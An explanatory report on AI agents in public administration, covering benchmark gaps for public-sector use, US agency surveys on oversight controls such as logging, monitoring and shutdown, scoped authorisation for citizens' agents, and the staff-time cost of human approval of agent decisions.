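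An office choosing an agent might hope to rely on published results from a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method that lets buyers compare systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmarks that would help a public authority. They concluded from the literature on public administration that a useful benchmark tests a chain of linked tasks, uses realistic material, covers work that public bodies do, and reports both cost and fairness between groups.

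A keyword search found about 1,300 papers, and a language model judged each one against these criteria. No benchmark met them all. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness; one paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither. Eight benchmarks tested linked tasks relevant to the public sector, in fields such as court work, climate finance, logistics and security, but none covered benefits or taxes.

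To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people to a paper. On whether a benchmark tested linked tasks, the model and the people reached only 29% on a measure of agreement where 60% counts as moderate. The model accepted far too many papers on this criterion (27% against 9% for the people), which Rystrøm and colleagues argue makes their negative result safer. On public-sector relevance, however, the model accepted fewer papers than the people did (15% against 24%), so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main result probably holds, because the model's labels matched the people's closely on cost and fairly well on fairness, though the people often disagreed with one another about fairness.

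A high benchmark score gives a housing office little idea of how an agent will treat its tenants. The office can learn more by running the agent, cut off from live records, on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. If the agent makes no serious errors on 300 such claims, the office can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%, which still allows up to 100 in 10,000 claims. The office would need a larger sample to compare groups, such as tenants who write in another language, and would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

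### How many agencies have these controls

Most figures on AI agents in government come from surveys of US officials by companies with something to sell. In the Market Connections survey, 77% of executives called oversight frameworks essential, but their answers about what their own agencies had in place varied greatly.

| Control | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Logs of all AI actions | 89% |
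| Documented escalation policy | 84% |
| Structured review after incidents | 79% |
| Framework for continuous monitoring | 30% |
| Documented shutdown procedure | 29% |
| Policy for testing before deployment or for general use of agents | 20% |
| Framework for responding to incidents | 8% |

Agencies seem much better at recording what an agent does than at monitoring or stopping it. A log that nobody reads can help a tenant appeal a wrong refusal, but it will not prevent the next one. The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, however. Most respondents' agencies were still exploring agents or planning pilots, so they had no urgent need for a way to shut agents down.

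Survey results depend heavily on the question asked, as a survey of 100 federal IT leaders by MeriTalk and the consultancy ICF shows. In it, 45% said they already used agents in at least one working process, compared with 15% in the Market Connections survey. Although 94% felt prepared on security and oversight, only 35% had defined rules for human review or escalation, and only 34% had made clear who holds decision authority. In the Market Connections survey, 84% reported an escalation policy. Executives probably answer more generously when asked whether they are ready than when asked what they have done.

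The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton polled 105 federal decision-makers in April 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, 58% said their agencies had deployed or were piloting agents, and 28% were highly confident of doing so securely. Of those polled, 22% said their organisation had not settled who is accountable when an agent causes an incident.

Official records on high-impact AI in general also show a gap between agencies' claims and their controls. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, for the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required risk management fields for 90 deployed systems and withdrew four others from use. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed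 independent review.

### Agents that act for citizens

Citizens can use AI agents too. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, spent months trying to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia before she tried an agent. According to MeriTalk, the agent found that the refund was held up for lack of a utility bill proving her address, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up with the city by phone. When she described this in November 2026, she did not yet know whether she would get the refund.

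An office that receives a call from an AI agent has to know whom the agent represents and whether it may act for her. People often solve this by giving the agent their password, but Gleason pointed out that the agent then has the same access as the person, even if she wants it to do only a few things. A tenant who gave an agent her password to get help with one missing payslip would also let it change her bank details.

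A separate authorisation that names the tenant, the agent, the permitted tasks and an end date would be safer. She could allow an agent to upload documents and ask about progress until the end of March, but not to withdraw the claim. The office would have to check the authorisation each time the agent acts, because a copy saved in January would still look valid after she cancelled the authorisation in February. She also needs a list of the agents she has authorised. For statements with legal consequences, such as her income, the office could ask her to confirm the final version herself, so that she does not make a false declaration because an agent guessed.

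The volume of requests could become a problem because agents can easily send repeated requests. If 10,000 tenants each had an agent that sent a daily progress enquiry for eight weeks, the office would receive 560,000 enquiries. With a status page that agents can read, most of these would not need a reply from staff.

Appeals are different, because a rise in appeals may reveal that a system is faulty. If agents had raised Michigan's appeal rate from 7% to half of all fraud findings, the agency would have had to handle nearly 34,000 cases and would have found it much harder to overlook the averaged wages. An office that restricted appeals by agents to protect its staff would lose this warning. It would do better to group appeals that raise the same point and decide that point once for everyone. It would also have to keep its phone lines and counters open, or tenants without an agent would wait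 behind those who have one.

### Whether tight limits cancel the gain in speed

The most obvious objection to all these controls is that they use up the time the agent saves. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* also describes how too much supervision can cancel the benefits of autonomy. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, said of the department's most ambitious uses that unless people get out of the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor".

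His example is strong. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, the agency that oversees trucking carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent carriers go undetected. Since staff cannot check most carriers, an agent that works with little supervision may check some that would otherwise go unchecked. But the tasks he would hand over first, such as asking a carrier for documents, are low-risk, and he accepts that the government must be able to explain its decisions.

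The staff time a limit requires depends on where the office sets it. Suppose a caseworker needs 40 minutes for each housing claim, and the office receives 10,000 claims a year.

| Arrangement | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers do everything | 6,667 |
| Agent works, official approves each of 40 steps (1 minute each) | 6,667 |
| Agent works, official approves each result (10 minutes) | 1,667 |
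| Agent decides clear approvals, official handles the other 15% (20 minutes each) | 500 |

The figures are invented, but they show that Saini is right that requiring a person to approve every step saves no time. Requiring approval of every result still saves three quarters of the time. Letting the agent grant clear claims alone saves another 1,167 hours, less than one full-time post, and tenants with clear claims no longer have to wait for a signature. Removing people from the remaining cases would save only 500 more hours, and those cases are the refusals and doubtful claims, where a mistake does the most harm.

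Some of the largest gains from AI agents may not require giving them authority to make decisions. PYMNTS reports that Virginia cut permit processing times by nearly 80% after using agents to scan regulatory documents. The report gives no method, so it is hard to know how much of the cut the agents caused. But reading documents and proposing changes is drafting work, which agents can do without authority to issue permits.

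Continuous monitoring is harder for a small town than for a federal department. The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), an Urban Institute guide for US state and local agencies, accepts that small teams may be unable to meet every goal. It advises them to deal with the largest risks first, write down what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. This approach is reasonable for an agent that drafts letters. But if nobody in the town hall has time to read the log, the town should not let the agent refuse claims, however well staff have documented the gap.
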